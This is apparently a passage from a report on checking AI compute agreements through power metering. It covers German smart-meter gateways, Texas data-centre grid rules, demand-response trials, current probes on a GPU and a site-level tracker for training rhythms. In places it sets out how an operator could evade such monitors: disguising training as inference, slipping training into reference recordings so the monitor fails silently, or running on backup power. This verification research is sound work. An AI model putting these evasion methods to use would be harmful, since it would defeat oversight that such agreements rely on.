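The gateway can also carry commands to equipment such as car chargers and heat pumps. BSI requires a secure channel for these commands, which go from an authorised company to a control unit beside the device without passing through the meter. Permission to receive readings does not include permission to send commands. Power Plus Communications' *Security Target SMGW Version 2.2* (2024), the security specification of one certified gateway, notes that controlling a customer's devices this way requires consent, a contract or a legal obligation.

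Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act lets a local grid operator temporarily reduce the power of certain devices when its grid is close to overload. The rule covers devices such as car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries that draw more than 4.2 kW and entered service since 2024. The operator must leave each device at least 4.2 kW, so it could turn an 11 kW charger down but not off. It can't use the rule to limit the customer's lights, oven or computers. In return for accepting these reductions, the customer pays lower network charges. The rule applies only to low-voltage connections, so it doesn't cover a large data centre.

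BSI has started to move this kind of control closer to the gateway. The 2024 profile contains a package of requirements for power limitation, and BSI's *Technical Guideline TR-03109-1* lists a discussion paper on storing proof of control commands in the gateway. If a customer complained that a charger had stopped overnight, such a record could help show whether the grid operator had sent a command.

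### What Texas requires of large data centres

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that covers most of the state. By late July 2026, large customers had asked it for 474 GW of connections, about five times the grid's record demand. Roughly 90 percent of the requests came from data centres. Many of these projects will never be built, and developers often apply in several places for the same project.

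The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, enacted in 2025 and usually called SB 6, sets the rules for connecting such customers. Its connection standards apply to new or expanded sites with a total load above 75 MW, or above a lower threshold if the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, decides one is necessary. The 120 MW site in the earlier examples would be covered if it applied for a connection now. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) reports that under the commission's March 2026 draft, a site that already had a 75 MW connection would come under the rules only if it added at least another 75 MW.

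An applicant must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one. A connected site must also report its backup generators if together they can supply at least half of its demand. The utility passes the generator information to ERCOT, which can also obtain other information the utility has collected to check compliance. Customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains this way is exempt from the state's public-records law. The statute does not require any information about the chips in the building or the work they do.

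The commission adopted the connection standards in September 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power. A standard contract is still in draft, with comments due by 14 December. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the draft requires customers to disclose data on their energy and water use and lets ERCOT and commission staff audit and verify that data. If the commission keeps that clause, Texas will have a stronger check on paper than the EU's energy labels, which do not require outside verification.

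Texas is also auditing projects waiting for a grid connection. Governor Greg Abbott ordered the audit on 3 August, and ERCOT paused the approvals that let data centres of 75 MW or more start drawing power. That pause still appeared to be in force at the end of November. ERCOT sent more than 400 projects a survey of over 250 questions and required them to attest that their answers were accurate (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026). Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, thought the questions on energy and water were relevant but expected developers to object to those on finances and ownership. An AI verifier might get more cooperation by asking only about power.

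### Asking, ordering and switching off

SB 6 contains three different ways to reduce a data centre's load:

| Power | How it works in Texas | Who reduces the load | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | ERCOT pays sites that have offered to cut their load in an emergency | The operator | The load stays on and the operator risks its payment |
| Ordering | ERCOT has the utility require a site to use backup generators or cut its load | The operator | The load stays on and the operator breaks the rules |
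| Switching off | The utility disconnects the site when supply runs short | The utility | The load goes off anyway |

The paid service is for customers with a demand of at least 75 MW. ERCOT must give them at least 24 hours' notice, and they must keep their demand at the reduced level until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely let them return. A site that already cuts its load when wholesale prices rise cannot take part, because ERCOT would be paying for a reduction that would probably have happened anyway.

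ERCOT may order a reduction only after it has used the other reserves available on the market, apart from those that keep the grid's frequency stable. It gives the order to the utility, which passes it to the site.

Disconnection is the last resort, when the grid would otherwise collapse. In Utility Dive's article on SB 6, an energy company executive recalled that millions of Texas households lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 while nearby industrial sites kept running. SB 6 now requires utilities to have a procedure for disconnecting large customers and to install any necessary equipment before connecting them. Utility Dive reports that this requirement also has a 75 MW threshold, but the statute applies it to any customer connected at transmission voltage after 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas sites.

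Only switching off requires the right to control equipment. An intruder who took over the utility's switch could cut off the site, whatever the law allowed. An intruder could also forge an order, but the operator could phone the utility before obeying it. Even the switch gives much less access than an account on the servers, because it is outside the computing equipment. Whoever operates it can cause an outage but can't read a model or change a program.

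Texas has also had to decide how these powers apply when a data centre takes electricity directly from a power plant next door. In July 2026 the commission approved such an arrangement with a wind farm. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the data centre must reduce its load quickly in grid emergencies. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the cut can exceed the paired generator's capacity. For example, the grid operator could require a 200 MW data centre beside a 100 MW wind farm to cut its load by more than 100 MW.

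A meter on the grid connection would miss the wind farm's electricity, just as it would miss that of xAI's turbines.

### A cluster that cut its own power

An operator can reduce its load on request without giving the grid company access to its servers. Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose, tested the idea in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025 with Oracle, Nvidia and local utilities. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in a commercial Oracle data centre.

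The utilities required the cluster to reduce its power by 25 percent from its average load, hold the reduction for three hours, and take 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up. Afterwards it had to stay below its earlier load, so that postponed work did not cause a new peak. The cluster met these requirements on 1 May and 3 May, during periods of high demand on two local grids.

Emerald AI's software determined how to make the cuts. It could lower the GPUs' power limits, pause jobs or give a job fewer GPUs. The researchers had chosen typical AI jobs for the trial and, after consulting industry partners, labelled each by how much slowing it could tolerate, from none to 50 percent over several hours. The software left the least flexible jobs alone, such as those answering users' requests in real time. No job slowed more than its label allowed, either in the two main events or across the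 trial's 33 experiments.

The trial shows that a cluster can make such a cut, but the utilities did not measure it independently. Emerald AI took the power readings from the GPUs' own telemetry, which covers only part of the load. At their usual limit of 400 W each, the 256 GPUs would draw about 102 kW, so a cut of a quarter would save about 26 kW. If the CPUs, fans and other equipment drew a steady 60 kW, the same cut would be 16 percent of the cluster's total power.

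A later test in London, described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), used better measurements and ran 96 newer GPUs in a 130 kW cluster for five days. The British grid company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests through an online portal, some without warning, and the cluster met every target. In one test it cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds, and in others it held cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. The data centre's owner, Nebius, supplied rack-meter readings to help check the GPU figures. A verifier would want its own meters, because these belonged to the operator's side.

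In both tests, the outsiders could request a power level for the cluster, but the operator's software chose which jobs to slow down. An AI auditor could divide control with the operator in the same way. The auditor would need a way to send requests and a meter to check the response, but would have no account on the cluster.

### Checking a reduction against a baseline

A meter shows how much electricity a site used. To say how much it saved, the two sides also have to agree on how much it would have used without the request. This estimate is the baseline:

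Reduction = baseline − metered use

A common way to set the baseline is to average the site's use at the same time of day over recent similar days, then adjust for its load shortly before the event. Suppose the 120 MW site agrees to cut its use by 25 percent from 2 to 5 p.m., and it averaged 120 MW during those hours over the last ten working days. The baseline for the three hours is 360 MWh. If the verifier's meter records 270 MWh, the reduction is 90 MWh.

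A meter with a 1 percent error would be wrong by at most 2.7 MWh, so the main uncertainty is the baseline. If a large training run had ended that morning, the site might have drawn only 110 MW in the afternoon anyway. Its true reduction would then be 60 MWh, a third less than the calculated figure. An AI cluster's load depends on which jobs are running, so its recent average can be a poor predictor of its load on a given afternoon.

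Operators can also inflate a baseline deliberately. Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, normally generated much of its own electricity. In 2012 the US energy regulator FERC alleged that the mill had run its generator less while the grid operator was setting its baseline, so that it bought more power than usual. When the mill later returned to normal operation, it collected payments for "reducing" its demand. The company settled in 2013 and paid a $10 million penalty. An accurate meter would not have prevented this, because the mill did buy the extra electricity.

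The two sides can avoid the problem by agreeing on a fixed limit. If the site promises to stay below 90 MW from two until five, the verifier only has to check the meter and doesn't need to know what the site would have done otherwise. An agreement to restrict AI computing would be easier to check if it set such limits, though a lower limit may barely slow the computing, as on the EPFL cluster. Operators can also run paused jobs later, so a three-hour cut may hardly change the amount of computing done in a month.

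### What an AI auditor could copy

The German division of roles would suit an AI check well. An independent company could administer the meter at a data centre, so neither the AI operator nor the auditor would have to let the other do it. The auditor would be the named recipient of the readings and could check that they came from the right device. The operator would take the consumer's place. It would keep a log of everything the meter sent and could make sure that the auditor received only the agreed figures.

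The two sides would have to decide how frequent the readings should be. Quarter-hourly totals would be enough to check energy use or a power limit, and they would hide the once-a-second rhythm of a training run. To detect that rhythm, the auditor would need at least two readings a second, or 1,800 every quarter-hour. The operator would have good reason to resist, since such frequent readings reveal much more about its work.

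The auditor could also use requests for reductions to check that a meter is connected to the right equipment. It could ask the operator, at a random moment, to lower a declared cluster's power by 25 MW for ten minutes. If the trusted meter showed no drop, either the cluster was getting its electricity from somewhere else or the operator hadn't complied. A drop of the right size would be weaker evidence, because the operator could have turned down other equipment on the same cable.

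Backup power is a bigger problem for an AI auditor than for a grid company. Texas lets a site respond to an emergency order by starting its generators, because the grid gets the same relief whether or not the computers stop. An auditor checking that a training run has paused needs to know that the computers have stopped, and they could keep running on generators or, for a few hours, on a battery behind the meter. The auditor would therefore have to meter the generators and batteries as well.

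Physical security would be harder too. BSI's evaluators test whether the gateway can withstand highly capable attackers, but its physical protection only has to leave signs that someone has opened it. The rules also rely on the consumer's premises for basic protection of the gateway and the meter, and in an AI check those premises belong to the party the auditor is monitoring. A household that bypasses its meter might save a few hundred euros a year, but a company or state could have a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars to hide and could pay engineers to spend months on a single meter. The auditor would therefore need inspections and seals well beyond those on a household meter.

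Missing readings would also matter more in an audit than in billing. The German profile does not cover the gateway's availability. If a bakery's gateway stops working for a week, the supplier can estimate the consumption and correct the bill later. An auditor can't rely on an estimate, because the cluster might have run a prohibited job during that week. An agreement would have to set a deadline for the operator to let someone repair the meter, and specify what the auditor may conclude if the operator misses it.

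The German system depends on certificates that everyone accepts because BSI vouches for them, and ERCOT's orders are enforceable because Texas can penalise companies that ignore them. The United States and China would probably not accept each other's security agencies in BSI's role. They could require two signatures on every reading, one with a key from each side, so that neither could forge a reading alone. They would still have to agree on who builds the meter and who may open it for repairs.

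## A current probe on a single GPU

A digital signature can prove which meter a reading came from, but a verifier can learn very little from a quarter-hourly total about what the computers were doing. To recognise the work, the verifier has to take readings much more often and much closer to the chips. Two experiments in autumn 2026 tested this with a coil around one GPU's power cable. Kimpson and colleagues point out that readings from a separate sensor reach the verifier without passing through any chip or software that the operator controls.

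### How the coil reads the current

The instrument is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wire that closes around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around it changes too, which produces a small voltage in the loop. Someone has to open the server to fit the coil, but they don't have to cut the cable. The coil cannot send commands to the GPU, so the verifier can only take measurements.

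For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped the coil around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 NVL, a GPU on a plug-in card, which the company Amodo Design hosts for security research. Two months later, Kimpson (2026) used the same type of GPU and coil at the same company for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

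The coil can't measure a steady current because it responds only to fluctuations faster than about 34 cycles a second. Slower patterns still show up, since the fast fluctuations grow stronger or weaker as the work changes. The coil also misses any current the card draws through its slot in the server. Without the steady current or the voltage, a verifier can't calculate watts or joules. The coil can help identify the kind of work, but the verifier would still need an ordinary meter to measure its energy use.

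An oscilloscope turns the coil's voltage into numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp took about 10 million readings a second and Kimpson about 200,000, while two a second can be enough to detect the rhythm of training at a whole site. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy fell by only two percentage points, because nearly all the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. A slower instrument would be cheaper and might expose fewer of the operator's secrets.

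### Why training stands out

Training repeats a step with three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the GPU works out how each parameter should change to improve the predictions. Rahman and Tajdari note that this takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. In the parameter update, the GPU applies those changes. Inference uses only the forward pass.

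The update is the easiest phase to recognise. In the other two, the GPU multiplies large tables of numbers and its current fluctuates strongly. In the update, it does only a little arithmetic on each parameter, so it probably spends most of the time moving numbers in and out of memory. The signal from the coil becomes much quieter for a moment. Gargiulo and Kulp measure this as follows:

Dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median level)

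Both levels refer to the strength of the coil's signal during a five-second recording. If the median is 10 units and the signal briefly drops to 3.2, the depth is 0.68. During steady inference, the depth stays near zero. An idle GPU produces a weak signal too, so the researchers also check which frequencies remain in the dip. During an update, most of the signal is below 10,000 cycles a second, whereas an idle GPU leaves mainly higher-frequency noise.

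### Learning to recognise training

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded known workloads and fitted a program to tell them apart. They ran 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, in inference and in three ordinary kinds of training, ten times each. They also ran 25 non-AI workloads ten times each, such as sorting numbers or leaving the GPU idle. This produced 930 five-second recordings, about 78 minutes in total.

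The program is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. It first checks whether a recording contains AI work, then classifies that work as training or inference. It uses 30 measures of the signal's shape, such as how much of the signal falls in each frequency band and how regularly it repeats. None of these measures depends on the signal's overall strength, so the program does not need a measurement of how much power the GPU draws.

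The researchers tested the program by fitting it to some of the models and trying it on the others. It classified 97 percent of the recordings correctly. A program that always answered "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time, since 510 of the 930 recordings were of training.

All the recordings came from one GPU, so the result does not show that the program would work on another. The inference recordings also covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers, which is a large part of what a chatbot does. Kimpson later rebuilt the program from the published recordings and tried it on a model generating text, and the rebuilt program did not mistake any of this activity for training.

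Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four methods of disguise. They tested the program on each method after fitting it to examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the hidden training for three of the methods and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule based on the dip raised detection for the fourth to at least 98 percent. They had set that rule to raise no false alarms on their own recordings, so it could raise some on an operator's work.

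Concealment also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which the researchers report the slowdown. A run that normally takes 30 days would take between 42 and 98. This would be a serious handicap for a company racing its competitors, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that even a doubling of training time might not deter a state.

### Checking the work against a declaration

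A classifier that a verifier fits to its own chips may not work on an operator's different models, software or hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed that inspectors instead get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record the signals. After that, they would only compare new readings with the recording, and would ask to see the code again if the two no longer matched. To avoid detection, hidden training would have to look like one of the operator's declared jobs, which is harder than looking unlike training.

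Baker and colleagues suggested that the verifier could instead record permitted work on its own hardware. This would spare the operator a visit, but recordings from one set of chips would have to match the signals from another.

Kimpson found no earlier experiment of this kind with an external sensor. The reference recording came from the GPU under test. The declared work was running a small language model with 168 million parameters. Reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle counted as declared, and anything else was undeclared.

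Kimpson's program is an isolation forest trained only on recordings of the declared work. It repeatedly splits the recordings at random, and an unusual recording ends up on its own after fewer splits than a typical one. The program converts the number of splits into a score, which is higher for recordings that look less like the declared work.

The verifier needs two sets of recordings, which together form the reference. The program learns what declared work looks like from the first set. The second set determines how unusual a new recording must be before the program flags it:

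Flag if score > 95th percentile of the scores in the second set

The monitor checks the latest five seconds of signal once a second. It raises an alarm when the program flags three of five consecutive checks, so a single odd moment does not trigger it.

Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings and set aside one day's recordings for the test. That day contained 192 episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 of those, an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the remaining 141, the median delay from the start of training to the alarm was 3 seconds.

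The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Only 28.5 minutes were declared inference, all of it text generation. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour.

### What an alarm means

The two approaches ask different questions about the same signal, and they require different things of the operator:

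| | Classifying known work | Flagging undeclared work |
|---|---|---|
| What the program learns from | Examples of training, inference and other computing | Recordings of the declared work |
| What an alarm means | The signal looks like training | The signal does not look like the declared work |
| Undeclared work that is not AI | Should raise no alarm | Should raise an alarm |
| New permitted work | May look like training | Raises an alarm until the verifier records it |
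| What the operator has to accept | A probe | A probe, a full declaration and witnessed recordings |

Kimpson tested the monitor for undeclared work and a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's on 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI computing. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, and the classifier raised no alarm. Both responses were correct. If an agreement limited only training, an undeclared weather simulation would set off the monitor without exceeding the limit. The monitor's score would not help the verifier decide how worried to be, because training and non-AI work scored in the same range.

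Neither kind of alarm proves that anyone trained a model. Kimpson's monitor flagged every recording of a run in which the GPU did all the training calculations and then discarded the results. Kimpson and colleagues found the same limitation in whole-site power readings.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and nuclear inspectors treat anomalies in much the same way. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report for the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards programme, notes that anomalies normally have innocent causes and that a follow-up process determines how significant they are. An AI operator might likewise have started the wrong job or changed a model without updating its declaration. An agreement would need to specify how soon the operator must explain an alarm and when the verifier may look at the code.

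It is too early to tell which approach is more accurate. In Kimpson's test, the classifier also found all 188 episodes, with three false alarms in the 28.5 minutes of inference. But Kimpson had fitted it to recordings from the same GPU, including recordings of the declared work, so the test conditions were about as favourable as possible.

Classifiers fitted to other recordings did much worse. Kimpson rebuilt two from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data. The one that had also learned from disguised training caught the three hidden runs Kimpson tried it on, but mistook all the permitted prompt reading for training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time but missed one of the three runs completely. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's rebuilt program reached only 91 percent accuracy on the original recordings. Even so, a verifier who brought in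 a ready-made classifier could not have known which of these errors to expect.

### Loud and silent failures

The monitor for undeclared work depends on its reference, which may be incomplete. For example, an operator might declare that a GPU will generate text and sometimes sit idle, but the inspectors might forget to record it idling. Kimpson tested the effect of such omissions by leaving work out of the reference.

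When both sets of recordings contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the GPU was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless in this state, but the verifier will notice and can make a better recording.

The result was very different when idling was missing from the first set but present in the second. The program had not learned what an idle GPU looks like, so it gave those recordings high scores. The threshold is based on the scores in the second set, so it rose from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so to the verifier it would look just like a working monitor at an honest operator's site.

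An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by running training during the recording. The second set in Kimpson's experiment lasted about 28 minutes, and adding 90 seconds of training to it made the monitor miss one later hidden run entirely. The verifier therefore has to witness the whole recording and know what the GPU is doing throughout.

Inspecting code is harder than standing beside the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code the chips are running. They would also see some of the operator's most valuable secrets. The paper suggests that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country.

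Arms control has a similar problem. *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) reviews systems that compare a warhead with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that inspectors accept as real. If the template came from a fake, later fakes could pass as genuine.

The verifier can also test the monitor by openly running some training and checking that the monitor flags it. In such a test, Kimpson's working monitor flagged all the training, but the one with the faulty threshold flagged 0.17 percent, so a single test run would have exposed the fault.

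The test can miss a corrupted reference. After the 90 seconds of training had corrupted the reference, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the hidden run. Ordinary training looks very different from the declared work, so it scored above even the raised threshold. A good test needs training that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden training might. The verifier can build this monitor without examples of hidden training, but it needs some to find out whether the monitor works.

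A reference may also be too narrow if it comes from a single day. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of text generation each. On average, they flagged 11 percent of the rest of the run they came from and 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. The main reference, which drew on several days, flagged 0.6 percent of text generation on the test day. Inspectors would therefore have to come back several times before monitoring could start.

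### From one GPU to a cluster

Both experiments used a single GPU, and Kimpson's model was thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. No one has yet tested a probe on training spread over many GPUs. It may work, since Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry program worked on nine models of GPU and did better when several GPUs trained together.

Neither experiment included an operator who kept adjusting its methods to beat the detector, and Kimpson left out the method that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to detect. One of the hidden runs that Kimpson did test had a thin margin. Its lowest score was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629 that could plausibly have been 0.641 with slightly different recordings.

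False alarms that seem rare on one GPU would be constant in a cluster. If each of 10,000 GPUs had its own monitor and raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive more than 1,100 an hour. It could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when hundreds of GPUs raised alarms together, which would probably happen in a large training run. But a change in permitted work, such as a software update across the cluster, might also set off hundreds of alarms at once.

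The declaration would also grow, because a commercial operator may serve dozens of models and replace them often, and every new kind of work would need a witnessed recording. Kimpson did not test how this burden rises with the number of declared jobs.

At Kimpson's sampling rate, one probe produces about 400 kilobytes of data a second, twice as much as the power readings from all 12,500 servers in the earlier example. A small computer beside the probe could analyze the data and send out only the result, but both sides would then have to trust that computer too. The probe may also be harder to attach to other GPUs. The H200 NVL has its own power cable, but many GPUs in large clusters sit on shared boards and draw their power through them.

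All of this requires physical access, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously. The operator would want to be sure that the probes contained no hidden transmitter or other spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, and that the operator scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit what data they can send. The verifier could use enclosures that reveal tampering and inspect some of them at random.

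Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the check's errors small might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper, but they expect it to be less precise. Neither experiment used a probe on more than one GPU at a time.

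## A power meter at the data centre's supply

A verifier could put one meter on each cable that supplies the site instead of fitting a probe to every chip. These meters can't measure any single GPU's power use, but in a large training run, thousands of GPUs raise and lower their power together, and the combined swing can reach tens of megawatts. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues present a method for detecting this swing in a site's readings and test it on simulated data.

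The swing occurs because the GPUs wait for each other, so it is very small on a single GPU. When the researchers trained a model on one Nvidia A100, the GPU's power draw was about 370 W and varied by only a few watts.

### The rhythm of a training run

In each iteration of a training job, the GPUs compute and then exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) presents power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 GPUs. It explains that a GPU can draw close to its rated maximum power while it computes and close to its idle power while it exchanges results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the power draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 7 MW and 35 MW.

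The swing grows with the number of GPUs. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers, the fluctuations in total power grew linearly with the number of servers. If 10,000 servers each varied by 1 kW in step, their total would vary by 10 MW. The total would typically vary by only about 0.1 MW if the servers varied independently, because their fluctuations would partly cancel out.

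The iteration rate varies during a run. Each iteration lasts until the slowest GPU finishes, so one overheated GPU or congested network link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut a run's speed by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. A run that normally completes one iteration a second would drop to 0.8 a second if it lost a fifth of its speed, and recover once the fault cleared. A detector tuned to a fixed rate can lose track of the run when this happens.

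Some training methods let GPUs work without waiting for each other, which weakens or removes the shared rhythm. Choukse and colleagues note that these methods can produce less accurate models, but still urge developers to explore them because a steadier load is easier on the grid. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for synchronised training. In a side test with three other detection programs, they simulated a loosely synchronised run, and the programs detected between 47 and 100 percent of the recordings. If the industry widely adopted these training methods, a site meter would become less useful even if nobody was trying to hide anything.

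### Why inference has no single steady rhythm

A server running inference handles many requests at once. It processes each prompt in a short burst of high power, then generates the answer at lower power. Because requests arrive irregularly, the server adds new ones and drops finished ones at every step, so its power draw fluctuates at many speeds.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measured readings from a large inference site, so they modelled one. Their model combines random power fluctuations across a wide range of frequencies with short pulses for the prompts. They deliberately made the random fluctuations large. In the frequency range used to detect training, simulated inference power varies more than simulated training power, but its variation is much less concentrated at any one frequency.

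Power draw can rise and fall regularly during inference too. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs ten times a second. In some runs they kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever another finished. The requests began together and ended at similar times, and the power rose and fell with a period close to the average time needed to answer one.

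A commercial site is less likely to show this rhythm. The detector searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but a 500-token answer takes ten seconds if the model writes 50 tokens a second. Different servers are also unlikely to run in step. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, expect inference to cause smaller swings than training because fewer servers work together on it. But a site that processed millions of short, similar requests in bulk could produce a pattern closer to the one Wang and colleagues recorded.

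### Following a rhythm that moves

The detector looks for a rhythm that lasts but may slowly change speed. Its search range runs from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. It works in five steps:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into 16-second frames, each overlapping the one before by half. This gives 36 frames.
2. Calculate each frame's spectrum, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 Hz apart, so the search range contains 23 narrow bands, called bins.
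3. Divide the strength of each bin by the median strength in the same frame, and take the natural logarithm. A bin as strong as the median scores 0, and one 20 times as strong scores 3.
4. Find the best path through the frames, choosing one bin in each. The path gains the score of every bin it passes through and loses points whenever it changes frequency.
5. Compare the path's average score with a threshold. If the score is higher, report training.

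The comparison with the median in the third step keeps a general rise in the site's power from looking like a rhythm. The fourth step uses this formula for the path score:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

- V is the path score.
- N is the number of frames, here 36.
- j is the number of a frame, and kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in that frame.
- L(kⱼ, j) is that bin's score from the third step. The first sum adds these scores over all the frames.
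- |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| is the number of bins the path moves between one frame and the next. The second sum adds up all these moves.
- λ is the penalty for moving by one bin, which the researchers set to 1.
- "max" means that the formula uses the path with the highest result.

Here is an invented example with three frames and three bins:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
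| 0.9375 Hz | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

A path that stayed at 0.9375 Hz would score (2.5 + 2.0 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 1.67. A path that moved up to 1 Hz in the last frame would score (2.5 + 2.0 + 2.6 − 1) ÷ 3, or 2.03. The second path scores higher because the gain from following the rhythm is larger than the penalty. Random fluctuations also produce strong bins, but these are scattered across the range, so a path that followed them would lose most of its gains to penalties.

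With 23 bins and 36 frames there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to check. At each frame, the Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best path to each bin. It can discard the others because all paths to the same bin have the same possible continuations, so a worse one can never end up better. This reduces the search to fewer than 20,000 comparisons. Researchers had already used the algorithm to follow drifting tones in sonar recordings and to search for gravitational waves.

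Kimpson and colleagues ran the tracker on five-minute recordings of simulated sites where the main job was inference. They set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1 percent of the recordings exceeded. One recording, for example, scored 0.73, which is below the threshold.

The search range may be too narrow for some of the largest runs. Choukse and colleagues report that the time between dips in a GPU's power can range from less than a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Jensen and colleagues plotted a power trace based on the readings from that H100 job, and its largest dips came about 22 seconds apart, so a 16-second frame is too short to contain one full cycle. The job's power also fluctuated strongly at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, so the tracker might still have found a faster rhythm.

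A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. A 16-second frame holds almost five cycles of the slowest rhythm in the present range. A frame would have to last about 105 seconds to hold as many cycles of a 22-second rhythm. The rhythm would then have more time to change within a frame, which would blur it.

### Results on simulated sites

At each simulated site, one main job used 90 percent of the AI computing power. Four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The tracker's task was to classify the main job as training or inference from five minutes of readings.

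When the operator did nothing to hide the training runs, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of them at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It detected all of them when the cadence typically wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent when it wandered by 1.5 Hz, which is more than the width of the search range. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a constant cadence, but only 59 percent when the cadence wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23 percent when it wandered by 0.4 Hz.

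These rates depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real site. The part that simulates training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of how AI affects power grids. Ko and Zhu assumed, based on published measurements, that GPUs compute for 55 to 80 percent of each cycle and that power drops by an average of 30 percent while the GPUs exchange results. They could not test the finished model against the newest data centres because the operators don't publish such measurements.

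The simulation's 30 percent drop looks cautious, since Jensen and colleagues describe drops of about 80 percent on H100 GPUs. If real drops are that large, training may be easier to detect than in the simulation. The simulation's inference part has less support, because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and have not compared it with measured readings. A real site with more regular inference could cause many more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test the tracker on a real group of GPUs with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

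A verifier would also need to set the threshold again for each real site, preferably from recordings made while no large training run is under way. Someone would have to witness those recordings, as with the reference recordings for a GPU probe, so that the operator couldn't raise the threshold by training during them.

### How fast the meter has to be

A meter usually reports the average power over a short period, called its averaging window. If a whole cycle of the rhythm fits into the window, the high and low parts cancel out. For a smooth rhythm, this formula gives the share of the swing that remains in the readings:

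Share = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

Here f is the frequency of the rhythm in hertz, and τ is the length of the window in seconds. The angle πfτ is in radians. For a half-second window and a rhythm of 1 Hz, πfτ is 1.57. The sine of 1.57 is 1, and 1 ÷ 1.57 is 0.64, so 64 percent of the swing remains. The table shows what other windows would do to a 1 Hz swing of 30 MW:

| Averaging window | Share that remains | Swing in the readings |
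|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% | 29.5 MW |
| 0.25 seconds | 90% | 27 MW |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 19 MW |
| 1 second | 0% | 0 MW |
| 15 minutes | at most 0.04% | at most 0.011 MW |

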